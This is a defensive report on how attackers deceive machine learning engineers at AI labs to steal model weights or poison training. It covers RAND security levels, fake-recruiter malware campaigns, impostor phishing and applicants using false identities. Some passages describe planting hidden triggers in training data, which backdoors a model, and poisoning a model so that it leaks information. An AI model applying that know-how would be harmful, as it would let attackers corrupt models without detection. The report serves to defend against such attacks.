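# Social engineering of machine learning engineers as a route to weight theft or poisoning

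## The attack route and what it threatens

Social engineering means gaining access to a system by deceiving a person rather than by breaking a technical defence. Criminals and intelligence services use it against all kinds of organisations. At a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models), valuable targets include the machine learning engineers and researchers, because they write the code that trains the models and have accounts on the machines that run it. An attacker who deceives one of them may then copy a model, tamper with the next one, or interfere with the tests the lab relies on before a release.

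Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors in its 2026 share-offering filing that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more to try (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), lists 38 ways of getting at a model, from exploiting software flaws to armed break-ins. It includes social engineering among the ways to compromise credentials, which are anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, key, token or logged-in session. RAND rated social engineering as cheap and low in risk for the attacker, and noted that a stolen credential may complete an attack or may only enable a more advanced one.

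### From a deceived person to something valuable

The route has three stages. An attacker deceives a person, gains a foothold in an account or on an endpoint (a device someone works on, usually a laptop), and then uses that foothold to approach something valuable.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer on a lab's training team has published a paper, and a stranger claiming to be a doctoral student writes to ask about it. He sends some code and asks for help with it. The engineer runs the code on her work laptop, where it does what he promised but also gives him control of the machine. The lab has not yet lost a model, but the stranger can now do much of what the engineer can do from that laptop, including reading her team's code, opening its internal documents, and starting jobs on the computing cluster. He begins to look for a way to use this access to reach the model the team is training.

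A defender has a separate chance to stop the attack at each stage. The engineer might have declined, or run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code. The laptop might have blocked the hidden program, or the security team might have noticed it within the hour. Her accounts might not have given access to anything valuable. These chances are independent enough that a lab that does badly at one stage can still stop the attack at another. Even a lab that has trained its staff to spot attackers posing as students still has to consider what happens when one of them is fooled.

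Real attacks can differ from this case. An attacker can use a fake login page to take over an account without compromising the laptop. They can also tamper with a dependency, which is outside software that a program needs and that a tool usually downloads automatically. This deceives the engineer without contacting her, by relying on her existing trust in a familiar name.

### What is at risk

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model. RAND focused on them because producing them takes computing power, data and improvements in method, all of which are expensive. A competitor would need all of these to reproduce a model, but a thief with the weights needs only hardware to run them on and the model's architecture (the structure that the numbers fill), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND cited reported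 training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). These models are old and prices have changed, but weights are worth stealing because running a copy of a model costs far less than making one.

Stealing a model does harm beyond lost revenue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares a stolen model to one whose developer has published the weights, except that the stolen one might come without any of the mitigations. The people running it would also not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that give a lab some reason to be careful. The lab cannot recall a copy after exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of an organisation.

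The training pipeline is the data, code, reward environments and machines that produce a model. A reward environment is a set of automatically scored tasks from which a model learns by trial and error. Poisoning means altering training data, code or a software package so that what a developer builds from it misbehaves. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories, described two forms of data poisoning in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025). In the cruder form, an attacker mislabels examples so that the finished model makes more mistakes. In the subtler form, the attacker plants examples that contain a hidden trigger, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. In a 2017 demonstration that they reproduce, an image classifier mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign carried a small yellow square. A lab whose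 training has been poisoned still has its weights, but it can no longer rely on its model and may not know that.

Much of the best-known guidance on protecting models does not cover poisoning. RAND left it out of its list of attacks, reasoning that a weight thief is unlikely to need it, and said that protecting a model's integrity was outside the report's scope. That was a reasonable way to keep a long report manageable, but it means a lab can meet a demanding standard for preventing weight theft while having shown very little about whether an outsider could alter its training.

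An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and labs often use the results to decide whether to release it. Evaluation integrity is the assurance that nobody has altered or leaked the test items, the test software or the reported results. If an attacker falsifies a result, a lab may release a model it would have held back, or hold back one that was fit for release. Leaked test items do damage more slowly. The questions and answers can end up in training data, and a high score may then mean only that the model was trained on them. A set of test questions may also be small enough to e-mail, whereas the weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, which, as RAND pointed out, makes unauthorised copying easier to notice.

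### Why machine learning engineers are exposed

Staff at any company may open a malicious attachment, but machine learning engineers also run other people's code as part of their work. The quickest way to check a claim in a new paper is to download its code or trained model and try it. Following the ordinary corporate advice never to run a program from a stranger would make much of the job impossible. Smith and Ingram warned that model files from public collections can contain malicious code, and that attackers exploit developers' trust in popular sites. They attributed the problem partly to the field paying much more attention to making models perform well than to making them safe to load.

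The same people build on many outside packages. An engineer may choose only a handful of them, but each brings in others that somebody else chose. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, the experts whom RAND consulted rated attacks through software suppliers, including the poisoning of open-source machine learning components, as highly feasible for attackers at every capability level. The paper also lists social engineering among the methods open to all attackers, including a lone amateur with a few days and a budget of up to $1,000. Its explanation is that such methods succeed mainly because of defenders' human and procedural failures, so the attacker needs little skill.

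Those ratings come from the judgement of about twenty people involved in a 2025 workshop, not from counts of attacks. They also concern the theft of research know-how, which is easier to steal than weights. The workshop followed the method of RAND's earlier ratings for weight theft, which assumed a victim with the defences of an average technology company. A high score therefore indicates that an amateur could attempt the attack, but it is a weaker guide to how often the attack would work against a lab that has prepared for it.

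Machine learning engineers are worth targeting because of the access they have. To train a large model, they start jobs on big computing clusters, read shared data and diagnose failed runs at short notice, and tight permissions slow all of this down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observed that labs must share many techniques widely among engineers and support staff to use them, and that each additional person with access is another target for an attacker. They also noted that much AI research happens in homes, shared offices and conference venues, where physical security is weaker than on a lab's own premises.

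Engineers are also easy to find. Papers list their names, their employer and the specific problem they work on, and conference programmes show where they will be and when. An attacker can use that information to choose a target or to impersonate an engineer. In 2026, China-linked hackers posed as an Anthropic employee, among others, when they approached US policy researchers, according to *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The targets were not engineers, but the impersonation depended on strangers being willing to open a message from that employee.

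Recruiters also contact machine learning engineers all the time, so an unexpected message about a better-paid job at a little-known company does not look odd to them, though it would in most other jobs. This gives fake recruiters cover. None of these conditions is unique to AI. Open-source programmers run strangers' code, and executives are well known and often approached by recruiters. But an engineer at an AI lab often meets all of these conditions and also has an account on the training cluster.

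### A compromised laptop is not a stolen model

The three stages are distinct, and an infected laptop at a lab does not by itself mean a lost model. When RAND's experts judged whether an attack would succeed, they counted it only if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. Control of a company device with no useful permissions did not count.

Several barriers may stand between the laptop and the weights. The lab can keep weights only on servers, not on portable devices, which RAND recommends from the second of its five security levels upwards. It can encrypt the weights and hold the keys in a separate system. It can require a physical security key for sensitive actions, so that a stolen password is not enough. It can have engineers use a model through an interface that handles their requests without releasing the file, and require a second person's approval for anything more. It can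 also log and monitor every use, and limit how much data leaves the network and how fast (egress control), which especially hinders the theft of a file measured in terabytes.

These are recommendations, and a given lab may not follow them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that protection varies across the industry. Some developers have committed to securing weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. A single oversight can also undo much of a lab's security work. RAND gave the example of an extra, less secure copy of the weights, which leaves a model open to theft however well the lab guards the original. In the invented case, the attacker's success may depend on whether a colleague once left such a copy in a shared folder that the engineer's account can read.

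The public record is consistent with the view that the last stage is hard, but doesn't prove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although RAND counted at least one leading model that had leaked irreversibly by 2024. But many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the most capable state operations they knew of had never become public. The lack of documented thefts is therefore to be expected both if nobody has stolen a frontier model and if a competent intelligence service has.

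A laptop can itself hold a good deal worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper "algorithmic insights", and point out that these are in code on developers' drives, in documents, in messages and in people's heads. No lab can lock all of that in a server room. Unlike a stolen model, a stolen insight can't simply be run. The thief needs computing power and skilled staff to use it, but can then apply it to every model he trains afterwards.

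Server-only storage, copy-resistant interfaces and egress control are meant to stop large files such as model weights from leaving, but an attacker can poison a model with a small change to its training code or data. If an engineer's ordinary permissions let her make such changes without a colleague's review, an attacker who controls her laptop may already have all the access he needs. Stealing the weights can therefore take many more steps than poisoning the model, even at the same lab.

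### The deceived employee and the malicious one

In this report, an insider is anyone with legitimate access, whether malicious, coerced or deceived. Many writers use the word more narrowly. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), for instance, describes insider threats as employees or contractors who may misuse their privileged access. The engineer in the invented case would not fit that description, since she meant only to help a student. The wider definition is more useful here because the lab's systems record the same actions from the same account, whoever is behind them.

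A malicious insider and an outsider who has taken over an engineer's laptop differ in what they know. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that a malicious insider starts with valid credentials and familiarity with the systems, and so can poison training data or take weights without the elaborate intrusion an outsider would need. The insider knows where the valuable assets are and perhaps what the security team watches. The outsider has the engineer's permissions but not her knowledge of the systems, so he has to explore, which produces unusual activity that somebody may notice. The engineer is also helping him unknowingly and would turn against him at once if she understood what had happened, so labs have a practical reason to make it easy and painless for staff to report mistakes.

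Vetting and staff monitoring can help against engineers who are planted, bribed or coerced, but an engineer tricked into running malicious code would pass every check, both before and after running it. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argued that states seek access to US AI technology by recruiting insiders and by getting people hired remotely under false pretences. They proposed that labs adopt checks closer to those for government clearances, which examine finances, foreign contacts and travel, whereas normal commercial checks cover criminal records and past employment. Constantin reported that Anthropic has hired from the US intelligence community for roles that monitor its own staff. Anthropic also warned in its filing that state-backed actors or competitors might put pressure on employees after they join.

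Limiting what any one person can access helps against both insiders and outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices. RAND's third security level is the first meant to withstand insiders. Its measures include giving fewer people access to the weights and using interfaces that make the weights harder to copy, and RAND expected them to reduce the risk from those outsiders too. By RAND's account, a lab that stops at the second level leaves insiders out of its threat model, although RAND considered them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

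## Deciding which attackers to plan for

Defences that stop a lone amateur may barely slow an intelligence service, while those strong enough to stop both make everyday research slower and more expensive. A lab therefore has to decide which attackers it means to withstand before anyone can judge whether its security is good enough. Labs that decide this privately can reach very different ideas of what counts as secure. Partly for that reason, RAND proposed a common scale in 2024 so that people inside and outside a lab could discuss its security in the same terms. The scale matches five classes of attacker with five security levels.

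### How RAND rated attackers and attacks

RAND sorted attackers by the people, skill, time, money and existing infrastructure they can put into a single operation. The categories range from a lone amateur to a thousand specialists working for years, backed by up to $1 billion and the powers of a state. The middle category includes both insiders and crime syndicates. An insider has much less money than a syndicate but starts with access, and RAND judged that a lab needs a similar investment to defend against either.

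The 38 methods of attack fall into nine categories. Four are ways of breaking into computer systems: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it altogether. The others are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired. RAND listed a method if it found evidence of real use, if most experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

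RAND then scored each pairing of a method and an attacker class from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. RAND based the scores on consultations with the 32 experts it interviewed, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government national security specialists. The experts gave estimates, commented on RAND's draft scores, and debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or opinions instead of numbers, so RAND described the result as a "center of mass" of opinion and not a true average. RAND overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when attackers of that class had already carried it out.

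The scores are therefore expert judgements that nobody has checked against a count of attempts and successes. The experts largely agreed about digital attacks, including those on credentials, and about the weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about suppliers, spies and physical intrusion, and about what leading states can do. RAND suspected that its estimates were, if anything, too low, because capable states probably have methods that outside experts don't know about. It also warned against judging an attack by the price of its tools, since a state that already owns a tool pays little to use it again.

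### Reading two rows of the table

In the hypothetical case, a stranger posing as a doctoral student has to deceive the engineer and then get from her account to something closer to the model. The capability table in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* has a row for each step. The first is social engineering, and the second is "expanding illegitimate access", which means turning a foothold into wider permissions.

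| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Social engineering | Expanding illegitimate access | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | 3 (40–60%) | 2 (20–40%) | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 4 (60–80%) | 3 (40–60%) | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee's access | 5 (over 80%) | 5 (over 80%) | SL3 |
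| OC4: leading state group, standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | 5 (over 80%) | 5 (over 80%) | SL4 |
| OC5: leading state, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | 5 (over 80%) | 5 (over 80%) | SL5 |

An amateur outsider has roughly a 50% chance of deceiving an employee in a way that helps him get closer to the weights, and a 20–40% chance of expanding his access. A professional working alone is more likely to succeed at both, and a syndicate succeeds at each more than 80% of the time. The syndicate's advantage over the amateur is larger in expanding access than in deceiving employees.

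Some of that rise may be due to insiders. RAND scored each class by its most capable member for the attack in question, and the middle class includes employees who already have sensitive permissions. So the score of 5 for expanding access may fit a senior researcher better than a criminal group starting from a junior engineer's laptop.

RAND's definition of success already takes account of whether the attacker can carry out any attacks that must come first, so the score for expanding access includes the difficulty of getting a foothold. Multiplying the two rows to get the chance of completing both steps, which would give between 8 and 24 per cent for an amateur, would count that difficulty twice. Neither score is the chance of stealing a model, since RAND counted any real step towards the weights as a success.

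The scores also cover only one operation against one company, and a well-known lab should expect many. If three amateurs each tried social engineering once, and each had an independent 40 to 60 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be between 78 and 94 per cent. The true figure is likely to be lower because attempts on the same lab are not independent, and a lab that resists one amateur will probably resist the next. Still, a lab that faces frequent attempts is at more risk than the score for a single attempt suggests.

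Both rows stay at 5, the top of the scale, from the middle class of attacker upwards, so they cannot show whether a state is better than a syndicate at deceiving engineers. States do score higher in other rows, which means they have more ways to try again if deception fails. Finding an extra, less secure copy of the weights scores 3 for a syndicate and 5 for a state on a standard operation. Getting a spy hired scores 1 for a syndicate, 3 for a state on a standard operation and 5 for a state that has made the lab a top priority.

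All of these figures date from 2024, and RAND marked social engineering as a method whose nature could change very rapidly.

### From attacker to security level

RAND defined the first four security levels as protection that can "likely thwart" the attackers each level is meant to stop, or most of their operations. The definition of SL5, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted in 2026, is more cautious and describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by leading states.

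RAND started by assigning each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack it addresses. Even amateurs score above 1 on social engineering and on expanding illegitimate access, so a lab that plans only for weak attackers still needs defences against both. These defences begin at SL1 with basics such as staff training and multifactor authentication, and become stricter at higher levels.

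The same rule works less well for spies who apply for jobs. That method scores 1 for every class of attacker below leading states, so a lab that applied the rule mechanically would not start to defend against it until SL4. RAND did not treat the scores as a formula and adjusted its levels after further discussion with the experts. A lab should be at least as flexible, because people using false identities have already applied for jobs at Anthropic.

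A lab can use the two rows to decide how far to rely on its staff not being deceived. At a company with ordinary defences, an amateur's deception fails about half the time, so relying on staff gives some protection. It gives very little against a syndicate or a state, and the lab has to plan for an attacker who already controls an employee's account. RAND makes that assumption from SL3 upwards, where defenders must expect attackers to have unforeseen access or abilities. SL3 is the lowest suitable level for a lab that expects organised criminals, insiders or states to take an interest in it.

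Whether to go further depends on how much a state wants what the lab has. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year but give top priority to only a handful. A lab faces the fourth class of attacker if it is one of those hundred or so targets, which is easy to imagine for a company with one of the world's best models. SL4 is therefore a reasonable planning target for such a company, even if it currently operates at a lower level. SL5 is for a lab that believes a leading state would place it among its top priorities.

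Security levels apply to individual systems rather than whole companies. RAND treated training, research, internal use, public services and installations at customers' sites as separate environments, and allowed for stricter protection of riskier models. A lab could reasonably keep an old model at SL2 and its newest at SL4. But the new model is only as safe as the least protected environment that holds a copy, and machine learning engineers do most of their work in the research environment.

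The table does not show how much risk remains once a lab has reached its chosen level. RAND scored most attacks against a company at about SL1. It published the higher levels as sets of measures that experts thought sufficient, and said these were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The table shows that a syndicate will probably succeed against an average technology company, but not whether SL3 would cut its chances to 30 per cent or 3 per cent. The scores also exclude poisoning, so a lab worried about tampering can use RAND's attacker classes but has to estimate for itself what each class could do to its training.

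### Know-how is harder to isolate than a file

In July 2026 RAND extended the method to algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker classes and listed 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. They also defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which add measures to the corresponding levels for weights. Six of the vectors are new: drawing information out of people in conversation, leaks by former employees, surveillance from outside the premises, surveillance from inside, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later reveals insights.

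Most of these six do not require a file to leave the network, which is the main difference between protecting know-how and protecting weights. A lab can keep its weights on a few monitored servers, but it cannot confine an insight in the same way. Restricting access to a design document does not restrict a chat thread about the same method, and an employee who leaves will still remember it. Limits on outgoing data that would catch the theft of terabytes would miss a few sentences.

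Brass-Gershovich and colleagues described four properties that affect how hard an insight is to steal: how complex it is, how many people need it for their work, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can infer it from how the finished system behaves. A tuning trick is easier to convey in conversation than a data pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. The most valuable insights can also be simple. Participants in RAND's workshop observed that the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer design that most language models use, was simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

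In the hypothetical case, the stranger might never need to send any code. He could ask the engineer informed questions about her published paper and let the conversation drift towards her unpublished work. If she answers, he gets what he wanted without compromising her laptop. The workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat to insights, and they counted as part of that threat employees who give things away in casual talk or conference presentations without meaning any harm.

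Internal AI tools add another route, because a coding assistant that can read a lab's whole codebase may show users material they have no permission to see. The RAND report describes this mainly as a risk of accidental disclosure, but an attacker who has taken over one engineer's account could also use the assistant to see restricted material.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed compartmentalisation as the main remedy, which means dividing knowledge so that fewer people and devices hold a complete insight. At ISL1 and ISL2 this is ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information and a programme against insider threats. At ISL4 and ISL5 a lab might need isolated facilities, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, some of which may be impossible without government help. These measures directly affect how research gets done,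 because researchers learn from colleagues whose projects they don't strictly need to know about.

Because of that cost, a lab may sensibly choose different levels for different assets. If it thinks its weights are the more likely target, for example, it might choose SL4 for them and ISL2 for its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues left each lab to decide which insights deserve protection, noting that people disagree about whether the spread of general improvements in AI does society more harm than good.

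The scores in the two RAND reports measure different things, so they are not interchangeable. In the insights report, participants answered yes or no on whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score therefore mainly reflects agreement that an attack could be done, whereas a 5 in the 2024 table means a chance of success above 80 per cent.

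### Who appears to be interested

RAND's scores cover what attackers could do if they wanted a lab's secrets. To choose a level, a lab also needs some idea of who wants them, and much of the public evidence on that is indirect.

Former US officials discussed the question on 21 July 2026 at an open hearing of the House Intelligence Committee, part of a year-long review of how threats have changed since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, said in his opening statement that China and Russia had taken advantage of weaknesses in US counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing*, 2026). Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that anyone working for China's Ministry of State Security today would be "looking at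 frontier model companies" (Defense One, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that counterterrorism work after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese attempts to place spies in American firms.

The motive is plausible. In *25 Years After 9/11*, written testimony for the same hearing, former US Special Operations Command official Jones described Chinese cyber campaigns against US companies and universities as a way to skip long and costly phases of research. Jones was writing about technology in general, but few technologies cost as much to develop as a frontier model.

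The witnesses reasoned from motive and from China's record in other industries, and none of the remarks Defense One reported described a particular intrusion at an AI lab. The hearing was held to examine whether the intelligence agencies were equipped for new threats, which invites former officials to point out gaps. Their testimony is a good reason to include leading states among the attackers a lab plans for, but it doesn't show how often those states attack. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI under President Biden, also said that AI had already changed cyber operations. If so, RAND's 2024 scores for amateurs and lone professionals may now be too low.

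A month earlier, witnesses at a hearing of the House Select Committee on China had given similar warnings about economic espionage, but others there cautioned against broad measures aimed at China (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). RAND's classes are useful because they rank attackers by resources, not nationality. A lab can prepare for a well-funded state without deciding which one, or treating employees' origins as a measure of risk.

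Criminal cases are firmer evidence than testimony about motives, though there are few of them. At a later House Intelligence Committee hearing, Feith, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, cited the case of Leon Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. He had taken over 2,000 pages of Google's confidential material on AI while secretly setting up a company in China. Later that year US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a company conference room. According to Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, the Justice Department alleged that he had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. Both cases involve employees rather than outsiders who deceived employees, and neither concerns model weights, but they support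 treating SL3, the first level that covers insiders, as a minimum.

The companies' hiring suggests that they take the threat seriously. Ma reported figures that Reuters had compiled from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. The chipmaker Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of the salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000.

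Such figures measure concern, which can grow for reasons other than attacks. A company that is expanding quickly hires more people of every kind, and the figures do not show whether counterintelligence staff now make up a larger share of the workforce. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, when investors could be expected to ask about theft. A lab may hire counterintelligence staff because it has found a spy, because it fears one, or because a competitor's trouble has been in the news. A lab without such staff is not necessarily safe, since it is less likely to find any spies it has.

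## Checking recruiters, collaborators and job applicants

Recruiters write to a lab's engineers, outside researchers propose to work with them, and job applicants send CVs. Almost all of them are genuine, and a lab that treated each one as a spy would struggle to hire anyone or do any research. Labs need checks that are easy for honest people to pass but still make deception harder.

### Fake recruiters

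Since at least December 2022, attackers have been approaching software developers with fake jobs, in a campaign that security companies call Contagious Interview. In March 2026, Microsoft reported that it was still finding the campaign in its customers' systems, including those of business software suppliers and media companies. Naumaan and Rubio, researchers at the security company Proofpoint, describe the group responsible as North Korean, though Microsoft did not name a country in its report.

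The attackers pose as recruiters for cryptocurrency trading firms or AI companies and build trust by following the usual steps of hiring. They contact the candidate, hold a technical conversation, and then send a coding assignment. Such assignments often involve running an unfamiliar project, so the request raises little suspicion. The project contains a hidden program that gives the attackers control of the computer. In another version, the candidate visits a fake interview website, encounters a fake technical fault, and installs the program by following the instructions for fixing it.

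Microsoft attributes the campaign's success partly to candidates wanting a job and being short of time, which makes them less likely to question an odd request. Secrecy probably helps the attackers too, since a developer who is thinking of leaving has a reason not to mention the recruiter to colleagues who might have warned her.

The attackers take cryptocurrency wallets, the contents of password managers, access tokens for cloud services, and the signing keys developers use to prove that software comes from them. Some versions of the program also copy source code and documents, or record the screen and keyboard. A thief who mainly wants cryptocurrency will therefore also collect any work credentials an engineer keeps on the same machine.

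In a second campaign, over six weeks in April and May 2026, a group that Proofpoint calls UNK_DeadDrop sent more than 250 emails to people at almost 100 organisations, most of them in the United States. Naumaan and Rubio consider the group very likely North Korean. They track it separately from Contagious Interview but think it possible, or even likely, that the same operation has changed its methods. Contagious Interview usually starts on social media and leads to a staged interview, whereas UNK_DeadDrop skipped the interview and sent a link to the assignment in an unsolicited email.

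UNK_DeadDrop also kept changing its story. Its first emails offered developer jobs in several industries, including pharmacy and mortgages. Later ones asked recipients to review an open-source project and said that anyone who improved it might get a job. By late May the group was asking people to test a programming tool or help build a payment system for AI agents. Staff who had learned only to distrust job offers might not have recognised the later messages as part of the same campaign.

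Naumaan and Rubio examined ten of the projects, each published from a different account, and found sensibly organised files, working scripts and references to real technical standards. Some of the invented companies also had websites, although these were unfinished and probably AI-generated. Convincing work is now much weaker evidence that a stranger is genuine than it was when it took effort to produce.

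The figure of 250 emails counts attempts, not victims, and works out at two or three per organisation. Security companies mainly see attacks on their own customers, so the campaign may have been larger.

### How close the known cases come to a lab

Neither campaign appears to have singled out frontier labs. Naumaan and Rubio concluded that UNK_DeadDrop was after money, and most of what it stole or tried to steal was cryptocurrency and saved passwords. It targeted developers in general, at technology companies, educational institutions and financial firms. The AI engineers among them worked on cryptocurrency. Both campaigns often used AI only as a fashionable subject for a fake company.

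These cases are good evidence only about the first stages of an attack. Microsoft described real intrusions, so the method works on professional developers, and it does not depend on the victim's industry. But neither account describes anyone using a developer's laptop to copy a model or alter its training.

The case closest to the labs involved a different group with a different aim. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal logins or infect computers, by the group that posed as an Anthropic employee. Proofpoint calls the group TA419 and considers it aligned with China. According to Mascellino's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (2026), the group had been trying to steal the logins of people at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at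 least April 2025.

In February 2026, the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee in an email to a think-tank analyst who worked on AI policy. The subject line was a request for feedback on the military use of Claude (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). From July the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office, and later as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker.

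The opening messages invited the recipient to join an invented policy committee or to help with a Senate report on export controls, and asked for nothing that looked dangerous. Only people who replied received a link, which led to a fake Microsoft login page. According to Mascellino, the page relayed whatever the victim typed, including the one-time code, to the real Microsoft service, so the login succeeded and the attackers kept a copy of the logged-in session. Proofpoint recommended login methods that resist phishing, such as passkeys.

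The group targeted fewer than ten people in this campaign. In KSL's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, a Reuters story, Proofpoint said the targeting suggested "an intelligence interest in U.S. policymaking rather than technology theft alone". Stan's summary leaves out "alone", which wrongly makes it sound as if Proofpoint had ruled out an interest in technology, though the known targets give little sign of such an interest.

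Proofpoint linked the group to China through its malware, the servers it used and its choice of targets. China has long denied such accusations. The choice of targets is the weakest of this evidence, because other governments would also like to know what the United States plans to do about AI.

No published report describes TA419 approaching an engineer at a lab, and a policy analyst's mailbox does not give access to a training cluster. The case is still relevant to labs because their policy staff correspond with these analysts. A message sent from an analyst's stolen account would pass any check of the sender's address.

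### Applicants with false identities

Some job applicants also deceive the companies they apply to. Constantin reported that Anthropic, in its share-offering filing, described being targeted by "individuals seeking employment under false identities".

The statement carries more weight than a warning about the future would, because it says that the attempts have already happened. Companies list many risks in such filings, some of them remote. The statement does not say how many attempts there were, who was behind them, or whether any of the applicants got a job. Someone who applies under a false name might be working for an intelligence service or a criminal group, or might only want the salary.

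An attacker who gets hired is harder to deal with than a fake recruiter because the lab provides the laptop, the account and the permissions. The attacker doesn't need malware, and their first login looks normal.

An applicant can also do harm without being hired. Interviewers may talk about unpublished work to impress a strong candidate, or open a project the candidate has submitted, which carries the same risk as running a recruiter's assignment. Candidates may also see or overhear confidential information when they visit the office. Keeping public and private meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules limits this risk, and Constantin, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI does so.

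### Confirming who is writing

The easiest check is to confirm a stranger's identity through a separate channel. Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, received one of the emails that appeared to come from Parker. He told Reuters that it "felt slightly, nebulously off", according to KSL. He asked other people in the field about it and realized he was dealing with an impostor.

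Engler checked because he was already suspicious, and a better-written message might not have made him suspicious. A lab would do better to base the check on what the stranger asks for. An engineer can answer a general question about a published paper without knowing much about the person asking. She should confirm who he is before she logs in through a link he has sent, runs his code or discusses unpublished work. Most messages from strangers involve none of these requests, so the checking stays manageable.

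The contact details for the check have to come from somewhere other than the message. In the hypothetical case of the doctoral student, the engineer could find his department's website and write to him at the address listed there. She needs the real student to confirm that he sent the message. Learning that a student of that name exists would not be enough, because TA419 used the names of real people. With a recruiter, she could contact the company through its own website. Replying to the recruiter's email would prove nothing, since UNK_DeadDrop controlled the addresses it wrote from.

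Labs can also help outsiders make this check. The analyst who received a message from a supposed Anthropic employee had to work out alone whether it was genuine. A lab could publish an address where anyone can ask whether a member of its staff really wrote to them. This would cost little, and the lab would learn from the enquiries when someone was impersonating its employees.

Engineers should run a collaborator's code in a sandbox even after confirming the collaborator's identity. A genuine student may pass on a project that somebody else has tampered with, and an attacker who has taken over a real account can answer verification questions from it.

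### Keeping job-hunting off work devices

Microsoft advises developers not to take coding tests on a work computer that has access to internal code, cloud accounts or live systems. The advice is sound but hard to enforce, because an employee who is quietly looking for another job is unlikely to ask her employer about the rules. Employees are more likely to follow it if the lab explains the danger to everyone in advance and makes clear that it is not trying to stop people from leaving.

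Moving the test to a personal computer helps only if that computer holds no work credentials. Many people use the same browser account or password manager at home and at work, and either can copy saved passwords between the two machines. An engineer who follows the rule might expose the lab's passwords on a computer that the security team cannot monitor. Labs can reduce this risk by keeping work logins off personal devices. They can also provide a disposable test machine that staff may use for any outside code without giving a reason.

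A rule that mentions only job-hunting would also not have covered some of UNK_DeadDrop's emails. A conscientious engineer might review a stranger's open-source project during working hours without thinking of it as looking for a job. The rule should cover any code from someone the lab does not know, whatever the reason for running it.

### Reporting without penalty

Staff need to be able to report an approach without being penalized, even when the report reveals that they have been interviewing elsewhere. Formal immunity may not be enough, because an engineer has good reason to keep quiet if she expects her manager to hear about the interview and hold it against her when deciding on promotions. Reports should therefore go to the security team, which should not tell her manager how the approach came about unless there is a strong reason to.

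UNK_DeadDrop wrote to an average of two or three people per organisation, so an early report from one of them would let the security team look for the other messages and warn their recipients. Parker told Reuters that she knew of two people who had received suspicious emails in her name in early July, which suggests that the experts were telling each other about the emails.

Reports are even more useful after someone has made a mistake. According to Naumaan and Rubio, UNK_DeadDrop's program deletes its own files from the downloaded project when it finishes. An engineer who remembers what she opened, and when, may therefore save investigators a great deal of time. The lab also has to replace any credentials the attackers could have copied, and any delay gives them longer to use the old ones.

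### Verifying applicants

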